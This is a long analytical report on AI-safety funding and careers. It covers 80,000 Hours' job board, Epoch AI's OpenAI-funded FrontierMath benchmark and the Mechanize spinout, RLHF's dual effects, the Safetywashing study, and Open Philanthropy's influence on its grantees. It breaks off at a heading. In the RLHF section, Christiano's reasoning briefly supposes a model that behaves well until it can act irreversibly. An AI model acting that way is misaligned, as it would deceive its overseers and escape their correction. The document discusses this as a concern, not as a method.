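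An earlier Twitter poll gave some evidence that readers misunderstood the board. Of the 140 voters, 55 per cent had not known that it mixed high-impact jobs with ones meant to build career capital, and thought this mattered. Twitter polls are not representative, but Barnes had no better survey to counter it. The poll's organiser thought 80,000 Hours had mostly fixed the problem by September 2023, but called the board misleading again in August 2026.

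80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board but strengthened the disclaimer. By 8 August it had changed the notice to describe specific OpenAI jobs as "posted" rather than "recommended". The notice also mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff. For all three companies, 80,000 Hours replaced a link to "considerations" about working there with a link to "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called this an improvement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* had criticized the earlier notice because they thought it irresponsible to send anyone to OpenAI without describing how it treated employees.

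### What 80,000 Hours advises in 2026

80,000 Hours revised its guide to working at frontier AI companies in August 2024. Koehler (2024) announced the change in a forum post, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, and said that the events of the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The guide, which has the same title (80,000 Hours, 2023), was still in use in September 2026. Its verdict is "it's complicated", and its description of how many roles are promising has changed from "many" in the first version to "some".

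80,000 Hours now favours jobs in safety research, governance, information security, and the design of company safety policies. It advises readers to avoid nearly everything else, including sales, fundraising, communications and work on more powerful models, unless they trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It recommends an article by Karnofsky and discloses his ties to Anthropic and to 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Most of its facts about the companies date from 2024. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a good example to the industry, but it wrote this before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

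In July 2026, 80,000 Hours made its job board more focused on AI by no longer posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). The board's manager thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years and wanted experienced people to work on it. About 88 per cent of users were already clicking only or mostly on AI-related jobs. Those include jobs in government and at non-profits, so the change won't necessarily send more people to AI companies, and 80,000 Hours gave no breakdown by employer. Ellen counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board in July 2024, but there seems to be no more recent count.

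In comments collected as *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes has described a stricter policy than Hilton's, under which the job board does not list capabilities jobs at frontier companies. It also would not list a harmful job in the hope that one of its users would do less harm than someone else, or a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also addresses people who already work at these companies. It warns them that their influence "may disappear soon" and gives examples of OpenAI staff who used theirs. Two of them, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, did so after leaving OpenAI. Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

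### Who would otherwise get the job

One commenter on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that if OpenAI doesn't hire someone who cares about safety, it will hire someone who doesn't. Raemon replied that OpenAI is good at choosing staff, so anyone who gets an offer is probably a little better than the runner-up, including at any harmful work the job involves. Raemon expected the average hire's effect to be slightly harmful but close to zero.

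Which of them is right depends on the job and on the runner-up. Suppose that safety work and capabilities work can be scored in the same units, by how much they reduce or increase the risk from AI. The effect of one person taking a job is then

(S − C) − (S′ − C′) − W,

where S and C are the safety and capabilities work that this person does in the job, S′ and C′ are what the runner-up would have done in it, and W is the safety work that the person gives up elsewhere. In the table, the numbers are invented, the person hired cares about safety, and W is 3.

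| Job | Who would otherwise have got it | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A similar safety researcher | (8 − 3) − (7 − 3) − 3 | −2 |
| Safety | Someone who cares little about safety | (8 − 3) − (1 − 4) − 3 | +5 |
| Safety | Nobody | (8 − 3) − 0 − 3 | +2 |
| Capabilities | A slightly weaker engineer with no interest in safety | (1 − 10) − (0 − 9) − 3 | −3 |
| Capabilities | Nobody | (1 − 10) − 0 − 3 | −12 |

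For the safety job, changing only the runner-up changes whether the effect is positive or negative. The estimate in the first row is slightly too pessimistic, because the rejected researcher might do useful work elsewhere. If that work is also worth 3, the effect becomes +1.

The capabilities job does harm even when the runner-up cares nothing about safety. The effect would be positive only if the runner-up produced more than 12 units of capabilities work, compared with the careful person's 10. The careful person would then be helping by being worse at the job, a kind of plan Barnes refuses to recommend. The runner-up may also do the same work at a rival company. Taking the job then prevents none of that work, and the effect is −12, the same as if nobody else had wanted the job.

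80,000 Hours also thinks "someone else would do it" is a weak argument. High salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so another good applicant probably increases the amount of work that gets done. It adds that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen anyway.

It is less dismissive of an anonymous adviser's separate argument for capabilities jobs. The adviser reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field, while a safety researcher who trained in such a job might contribute much more later. But the average conference author is a poor proxy for someone OpenAI would hire to train its best models. The adviser also said that the point about small effects did not apply to big actors such as major funders.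 A job board that steers many people at once is in a similar position.

### Effects the sum leaves out

A safety team can make a company look more responsible than it is, even if each member does good work. Raemon worried about "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary product work as safety research. Another participant wanted the community to treat all work in the AI industry as shameful so that the industry would lose money and recruits, and argued that this could not succeed while 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at AI companies. The advertising has a real drawback for anyone who thinks such a campaign could work, while for others the harm depends on how far the company's reputation exceeds its conduct.

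Some of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues might gradually persuade a new employee to take the risks less seriously. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely, and adds that colleagues may also have good arguments. But pay that rewards staying makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. A person could therefore accept a job from the top of the table and end up in one from the bottom. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit.

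W also rises as more people join the AI companies, because governments and outside evaluators then have fewer independent experts to hire, a shortage Carlsmith acknowledged. Former employees can fill some of those jobs, but employers that need independence may distrust anyone who still owns shares in one of the companies.

Some of the missing effects are good. An employee can warn colleagues or the public if something goes wrong. Access to a company's models, computing power and researchers also increases S in a safety job, but much less in a sales job.

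### Where trained safety researchers work

Good data on careers would help settle some of this, but most of what exists comes from the training programmes. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors from AI companies and elsewhere, had trained 446 fellows as of *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It says about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but this figure does not separate company safety teams from independent groups. In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed 123 alumni and found that well over half worked for AI safety organisations, either non-profit or for-profit, though it warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

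In 2025 one researcher examined the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, to estimate how many were working at frontier companies outside the dedicated safety teams. Around 30, or 4.5 per cent, seemed to be. The number is rough because the researcher relied partly on AI tools and quick personal judgements, but it would have to be badly wrong for these programmes to be mainly a source of capabilities staff.

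A defender of MATS has argued that even a much worse record would be acceptable. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument works only if the ratio is what matters. Capabilities research would also have 5 per cent more people, which would concern someone who worries mainly about how fast it advances.

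*MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective*, a smaller follow-up, gives more evidence about who the runner-up is likely to be. It describes fellows who had stayed on for further research. By December 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 per cent had not found a job. The percentages would fit a group of only 18 or 36 people. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. If that is typical, the runner-up for a company's safety job is often another trained safety researcher, as in the first row of the table, and the benefit of displacing that person is small. But in Barnes's experience, applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge that a job needs, so the best candidate may still be much better than the next even when both care about safety.

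## Research by safety groups that also helped capabilities

A single piece of research can advance both AI safety and capabilities. A test that publicly measures AI's progress in mathematics also gives companies a score to improve. A method for making models do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Critics have raised the first objection to a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI, and the second to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

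### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as growth in the computing power companies use for training. In *Announcing Epoch*, its seven founders said they wanted to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Open Philanthropy gave the group its first listed grant in June 2022 and had given about $13.2 million in total by November 2024, when the benchmark appeared.

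The benchmark, FrontierMath, is a collection of original mathematics problems. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and the hardest take days. Every problem has an answer that a computer can check. Epoch paid outside mathematicians to write the problems, reportedly $300 to $1,000 per problem. To prevent leaks, it asked them not to discuss the problems by email or draft them in online editors.

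Epoch AI approached several potential funders for its FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to pay. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see 250 of them with their solutions. It would get the other 50, the holdout set, without solutions, so that Epoch could test OpenAI's models on questions whose answers no AI company had. Epoch could test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors couldn't practise on them.

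OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark built by Epoch, which Open Philanthropy was funding at the time. The only Open Philanthropy grant that Epoch lists for FrontierMath is $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, after the dispute about OpenAI's role.

### What Epoch told the mathematicians

The first version of the FrontierMath paper, published on 7 November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). A few hours before the announcement, Epoch updated the paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but the new version still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

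In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known who they were working for. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director and co-founder, apologised. He said Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. He said the contract barred Epoch from disclosing its funding source or what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

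Epoch AI later said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them did not know this.

In his apology, Besiroglu also said the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", although Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that he believed OpenAI's figure for o3 but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on that set.

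OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Several people urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on data without noticing.

### Whether FrontierMath helped OpenAI

Some readers doubted that a few hundred problems would speed up a company that already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on. Critics replied that a good test is scarcer and more useful than training data. If Epoch kept the questions to itself and graded each finished model, OpenAI would get a score a few times a year. With its own copy, OpenAI could test many small models and half-trained versions and keep whichever changes raised the score, even if it kept a promise not to train on the problems.

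Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot confirm it. OpenAI could also have built a similar test without Epoch. One reader, assuming FrontierMath contained about 1,000 problems, guessed that it had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which would be a small sum for OpenAI.

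OpenAI might have found it harder to recruit some of FrontierMath's mathematicians under its own name. Critics argued that some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would have refused if they had known that an AI company would receive their work. The complaint is serious even if FrontierMath did not speed up AI at all, because those people could not make an informed choice. It is also much better documented than any effect on OpenAI's research.

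Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started, and to publish this information. It has since been fairly open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states prominently that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's list of contracts includes work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, including an audit of the data.

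In June 2026 Epoch reported errors in 42 per cent of the test's problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338. Scores from the original version, including the one that caused the dispute, are therefore a poor guide to how good those models were at mathematics.

Epoch AI describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and accepts that much of its research may help advance AI. It chooses projects to inform the public. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, for much the same reason as Jaan Tallinn, who wanted to have more to give if AI advanced quickly. This gives Epoch a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

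### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found the company Mechanize. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quotes Besiroglu: "Our goal is to fully automate work." The founders expected automation to make everyone far richer and wanted it as soon as possible.

Mechanize started with software engineering. It sells training environments, which *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) describes as consisting of an instruction, a working body of code, and a grader that judges what the AI agent did. A benchmark like FrontierMath also includes tasks and a way to grade the results, but in a training environment the developer uses the grades to train the model to do better. Mechanize's founders were improving AI with skills they had used at Epoch to measure it.

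The announcement was unpopular (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Even a director at Epoch joked sarcastically about getting the news as a birthday present (Arab Times, 2025, *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*). Epoch's official account wished the founders luck.

Some critics felt that money meant for AI safety had trained people who were now speeding AI up. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Another person said that Mechanize's founders had more or less built the company while working at Epoch, but decided this was too strong after finding the post they had been remembering. Open Philanthropy did not fund Mechanize. Its backers included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Friedman had also paid for a pilot of FrontierMath.

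Defenders of Mechanize's founders pointed out that the founders had never hidden their views. Barnett and Erdil had spent part of a long recorded debate mocking the usual arguments about AI risk. The defenders argued that Epoch's donors had received the data and forecasts they paid for, and that anyone who took Epoch for a group of worried safety researchers had ignored the founders' stated views. This is a good defence of the founders' honesty, but it will not reassure people who think Mechanize makes a catastrophe more likely.

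Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed, and wrote at the time that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He put the chance that AI would be bad for humanity on balance at 15 per cent, and supported faster development, partly because some of his older relatives might live to benefit. He also said that his staff disagreed with each other, and that people much more worried than he was, including the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, relied heavily on Epoch's work.

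One participant in the debate asked whether a group whose views change should offer its donors refunds. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so it might have spent money from people who would not have funded the organisation it later became. Whether it owed them anything depends on what it had told them, which is not public.

The funders continued to support Epoch. Open Philanthropy gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and may well have decided on that grant before the news. But it has since given Epoch another $26.1 million, more than in all the years before, and $22.7 million of that came in October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in 2026. Neither funder seems to have published its reasoning about Mechanize.

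That is a reasonable judgement, since the three founders had left and Epoch's data is useful to people on every side of the argument. Larger grants may also reduce the original problem, because a well-funded Epoch has less need to sell a benchmark to a company whose models it will test. Coefficient Giving could also make its support conditional on Epoch keeping new tests from the companies.

One sceptic, who in 2025 thought it strange to worry about Mechanize because start-ups with wild ambitions usually fail, now looks wrong. Within months Mechanize was reportedly working with Anthropic, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). By August 2026 it had about 35 staff, and Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of them and license the technology. Google has since completed a deal, and Besiroglu and more than a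 dozen Mechanize engineers have moved to Google DeepMind, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider.

A company offers that much only for people who make a difference. But by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all building their own training environments, and other start-ups were selling them too. Mechanize probably made coding agents improve somewhat sooner than they otherwise would have. Epoch contributed even less to that, because Mechanize's founders might have started a similar company after working somewhere else.

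### How models learn from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has had a much larger effect on the industry. It addresses the problem that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, although most people can tell which of two answers is better. In a language model it works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people compare them.
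2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. It gives each answer a score.
3. The developer then trains the first model by trial and error to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person will prefer A is

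1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises an option's chance to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices.

Safety researchers developed the method's modern form. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. In one experiment, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the figure did, and a reward model trained on their answers scored the rest.

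OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper co-written by Christiano, reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it late that year.

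Open Philanthropy is connected to this research through its technical advisers, Christiano and Amodei, and through its general grant to OpenAI. Christiano later led OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the EA Forum page *Paul Christiano*. The 2017 paper appeared only three months after the grant, so the money can have paid for very little of the original work, though it may have helped pay for the work that followed.

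### Christiano and his critics

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do something irreversible. But he saw them as a foundation for better versions. He did not think all RLHF research was useful for safety, and said each project should address a real problem in alignment.

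On the downsides, he argued that RLHF was not yet very important to the companies' profits. Imitation learning, in which a model copies answers written by people, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. RLHF would matter more over time, but by then other people would almost certainly have developed it. He also thought that holding it back could be dangerous, because people would take longer to realize what AI could do, and progress would be more sudden when they did.

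A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* could not understand how anyone could write the post just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and attributed most of it to RLHF.

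The critic was right about the race, and Christiano's remark about profits looks wrong in hindsight. But the critic exaggerated the role of human feedback, because ChatGPT also had a newer model than the original GPT-3 and a free, simple chat page that anyone could use. The 2022 result doesn't show how much human feedback contributed either. OpenAI had first trained the small model to imitate human-written answers, the technique Christiano thought was nearly as good, and some of the model's advantage over GPT-3 came from that training.

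Another participant doubted that things would have gone very differently without safety researchers. They believed that the team behind ChatGPT was led by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who specialised in reinforcement learning. They thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and come up with this method or something just as good. If so, Christiano and his colleagues brought chatbots forward by however long Schulman would have needed, perhaps months. Nobody in the discussion had a good way to estimate that time.

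Whether even that was a mistake depends on what the method did for safety. One commenter recalled that ten years earlier, getting human values into an AI had seemed almost impossible, because somebody would have to write them all down. By 2023 people assumed every large company would train its models on human judgements by default. Safety researchers also tried things a product team would probably not bother with, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's errors extremely rare. These are real gains, but they don't overcome the two difficulties Christiano expected.

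### Safety tests that measure general ability

Funders could make these choices more easily if they knew in advance which research would make AI safer and which would only make it more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested one way to tell. Its title is the word Raemon used for presenting ordinary product work as safety research. For dozens of language models, the study combined each model's results on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. It then measured how closely the models' results on various safety benchmarks correlated with that score and with the computing power used in training.

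Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company can expect its next model to score better on such a test without any safety research, and can then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. A test with a weak correlation measures something other than general ability, but it could still be a bad test.

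The study covers models and tests from 2024, and newer safety tests may do better or worse. Its method also addresses a narrower question than the one raised by critics of Epoch and Christiano. A strong correlation suggests that a grant to improve the safety score would pay for an improvement that was coming anyway, so the money might be wasted. It does not show that the research would speed up AI. Training with human feedback might even have passed the test. OpenAI's 2022 paper found that this training slightly lowered the model's results on some standard tests of ability but made people like its answers much more. A funder who relied on capability scores would have seen little to worry about in this research, which helped make ChatGPT a success.

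## Whether groups funded by Open Philanthropy can criticise the companies

A funder can affect AI safety through the research it pays for and through what its grantees feel free to say. A group that gets most of its money from one funder, whose staff have friends at Anthropic, may decide that a blunt public attack on Anthropic is not worth the trouble. Several critics say that something like this happens to groups that depend on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replies that its grantees often criticise the companies and should do so more.

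### What the critics allege

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, made the most detailed accusation in 2024. He thought Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not embarrass it, say strange or controversial things, or annoy its allies. In his view, it would never tell them so, because admitting to such a rule would look bad, but those who missed the hint would "get less and less funding" or lose it entirely. He attributed much of this to the main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who he said did not want to strain his relationships or have any link to the political right.

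Habryka thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded its grantees attacking OpenAI, because the fight over Sam Altman's removal had left no relationship to protect. He called criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". He thought a grantee could safely mix praise with complaints, but Open Philanthropy might see it as bad judgement to call the company harmful or tell it to stop. He also thought Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about this, and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere. He warned that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide what they were doing.

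Another critic, who minded political caution less than Habryka did, described a culture in which people checked with each other before saying or doing anything and criticised action much more readily than inaction. This critic had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk to policymakers, apparently because it thought the people making them were too inexperienced. The critic also suspected that Open Philanthropy had steered so much talent into testing models and into voluntary company policies because it was biased towards trusting the companies. But the critic thought the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

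Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause in AI development, either as a policy or as a cause to campaign for. She says she now knows that the funder lied to her and that its real reason was to serve Anthropic's interests. An earlier appeal, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, said only that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". Both explanations could be true, but the claim about Anthropic is far more serious, and Elmore does not say what it is based on.

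A LessWrong writer asked whether anyone could name something Open Philanthropy had done that pointed to a plan other than "help Anthropic win the race". Someone suggested its grants to Redwood Research, to MATS, to a New York University group under Sam Bowman, and to Palisade Research, which studies how people could misuse AI. The writer was unsure about Redwood but rejected the others because many MATS fellows go to Anthropic, Bowman had moved there, and Palisade's best-known project was aimed at Meta.

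Almost no grant could pass this test. Anything that makes people expect more safety from AI companies will tend to help whichever company is best at it, and Anthropic can always try to hire good researchers. A fairer test would look for grants that would hurt Anthropic if they succeeded. For example, Coefficient Giving's offer to fund employees who leave frontier companies would cause Anthropic to lose staff.

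### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, answered the critics in late 2024. He had served on Anthropic's board, so he was not neutral, but he wrote that frontier AI companies "are creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He wanted the public to celebrate whistleblowers and the law to protect them.

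He said several grantees regularly criticised the leading companies in official statements, as did many of their senior staff. He added that such criticism "happens too infrequently". Groups that Open Philanthropy had directed money to also campaigned for some rules that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose, and for others that the companies supported. Grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes wanted opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about something fundamental, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

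Muehlhauser also warned against inferring much from a refusal. He said that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turned down most of the projects it saw, and that most of the explanations he had heard for particular refusals were wrong. Often the staff liked a project but thought another donor would suit it better, for example because the group preferred donors with no past or present ties to AI companies. He said Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks over the previous year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

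Some readers doubted that grantees criticised the companies as often as Muehlhauser said, so one of his colleagues collected examples. Muehlhauser later conceded that the list wrongly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Another critic on the list worked at the Alignment Research Center, which had received a grant in 2022. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague had gathered whatever was easy to find, so it shows that some grantees criticise the companies but not how many don't.

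In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings, Muehlhauser wrote that he had believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power. He thought that people who were certain of this should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly". He also thought that most of the practical progress so far had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A funder who believes this has a reason to prefer discreet grantees even if it has no wish to protect Anthropic, but people looking for a grant will notice who gets the money whatever the reason.

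### What Good Ventures won't fund

People in this argument sometimes confuse two decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff judged which projects were worth funding, and Good Ventures decided whether to pay for them. According to Habryka, Good Ventures used to approve almost everything the staff recommended, so a refusal usually meant the staff did not think the project was good enough.

That changed in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and would not by default enter new ones. Forum users who knew some of the details said these areas included wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, gene editing, and research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Alexander Berger said that the decision was the foundation's, not Open Philanthropy's, and that his staff would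 now set a higher bar for grants that might take up much of the foundation's limited attention. Staff could therefore turn down a project because they expected difficulty getting it past the foundation.

None of those areas involves criticising an AI company. The reasons Moskovitz discussed at length with forum users had little to do with Anthropic, though he had invested in it. He objected when people summed up his reasons as worry about bad publicity. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were more limited than his money, and that controversial grants used them up.

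Moskovitz gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. In 2019 Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy had funded a group that later supported Boudin, and people in the city blamed Moskovitz for it, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. He also did not want to discover again that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He held the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, partly responsible for such people being invited. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

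A donor is entitled to reasons like these, but they can affect much more than the projects he dislikes. Habryka said that several members of Open Philanthropy's staff had confirmed to him that an organisation doing any work in an excluded area would usually lose its funding for everything else too. Moskovitz agreed that he had needed to draw the lines broadly. When Habryka described how some of Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. His admission is the best evidence for Habryka's general complaint, because it comes from the donor himself. But people seem to have been afraid of upsetting Moskovitz, and nothing in the exchange suggests they feared upsetting Anthropic.

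The dispute over conservative groups shows how hard it was to learn where the limits were. Muehlhauser's reply said that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects "to several funders", but did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. When a reader asked, he said the foundation did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He added that Habryka had greatly exaggerated the restriction, and that good projects were scarcer than money for them. Habryka replied that if the reader had not asked, most readers would have assumed there was no restriction. He was probably right, and a conservative group deciding whether to start work on AI would have wanted to know about the restriction.

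Habryka also guessed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, in which case other donors could do little to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. The figure is too high now, since other donors provided about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Good Ventures also relaxed its position in October 2025, becoming open to research on the moral status of AI and to a wider range of right-of-centre policy work, though it still decides case by case.

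### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good test of whether harsh critics can get money, because its message has become blunt. It mainly did technical research until about 2022. Since then it has concentrated on warning about the race to build superintelligence, according to MIRI (2025). Its main awards from Open Philanthropy, and a later gift from Moskovitz, were as follows.

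| Year | Source | Amount | Stated reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Strong doubts about the research |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75M over three years | A very positive outside review |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65M over two years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.70M over two years | A committee's combined judgement |
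| 2026 | Moskovitz | $10M | None published |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains openly why the funder had hesitated to support MIRI. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, found it hard to judge the quality of its work, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. It changed its mind partly because a leading machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to reason about mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so these doubts cannot have been meant to protect it.

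The 2020 award was large enough for MIRI to depend on it. With the rest of the 2019 money, it would cover about 60 per cent of MIRI's budget for two years (MIRI (2020)). The award also shows why recommendations and payments need separate records. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives the amount as $6.24 million. The other $1.46 million of the award was to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders provided that money.

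Open Philanthropy does not seem to have made MIRI another large grant after that. It had always doubted MIRI's research, so it had reasons to stop that were unrelated to MIRI's public warnings. The timing might still look like a punishment for speaking out, because the money would have run out at about the time MIRI turned from research to those warnings. MIRI may also not have asked for more. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and it has received substantial donations from cryptocurrency investors in good years. There is no public record of Open Philanthropy refusing a request from MIRI.

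In early 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. The gift was bigger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and nearly three times the $3.4 million, including a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that MIRI had just raised in its most successful fundraiser (MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026)). By then MIRI was campaigning against the whole AI race, in which Anthropic was a leading competitor.

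This gift is hard to reconcile with a lasting ban on critics, at least by Moskovitz. It is weaker evidence about Coefficient, because MIRI names Moskovitz as the donor and does not say whether Coefficient's staff had any part in the decision. MIRI is also one of the oldest and best-known groups in the field, so a little-known campaigner could not count on the same treatment.

Some of Habryka's other predictions also look too gloomy. In 2024 he guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not get a grant from Open Philanthropy if it tried. Coefficient awarded Redwood a large grant the following year. Moskovitz is even supporting one of Habryka's projects, a new platform on which donors coordinate their giving. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* says the organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round. A participant in *Eric Dalva's quick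 takes*, a forum discussion, says that Moskovitz personally aims to give the platform about $5 million. The grants go to applicants and do not replace the funding that Lightcone lost, but Moskovitz would probably not support the project if he wanted to punish Habryka.

### Campaigners for a pause

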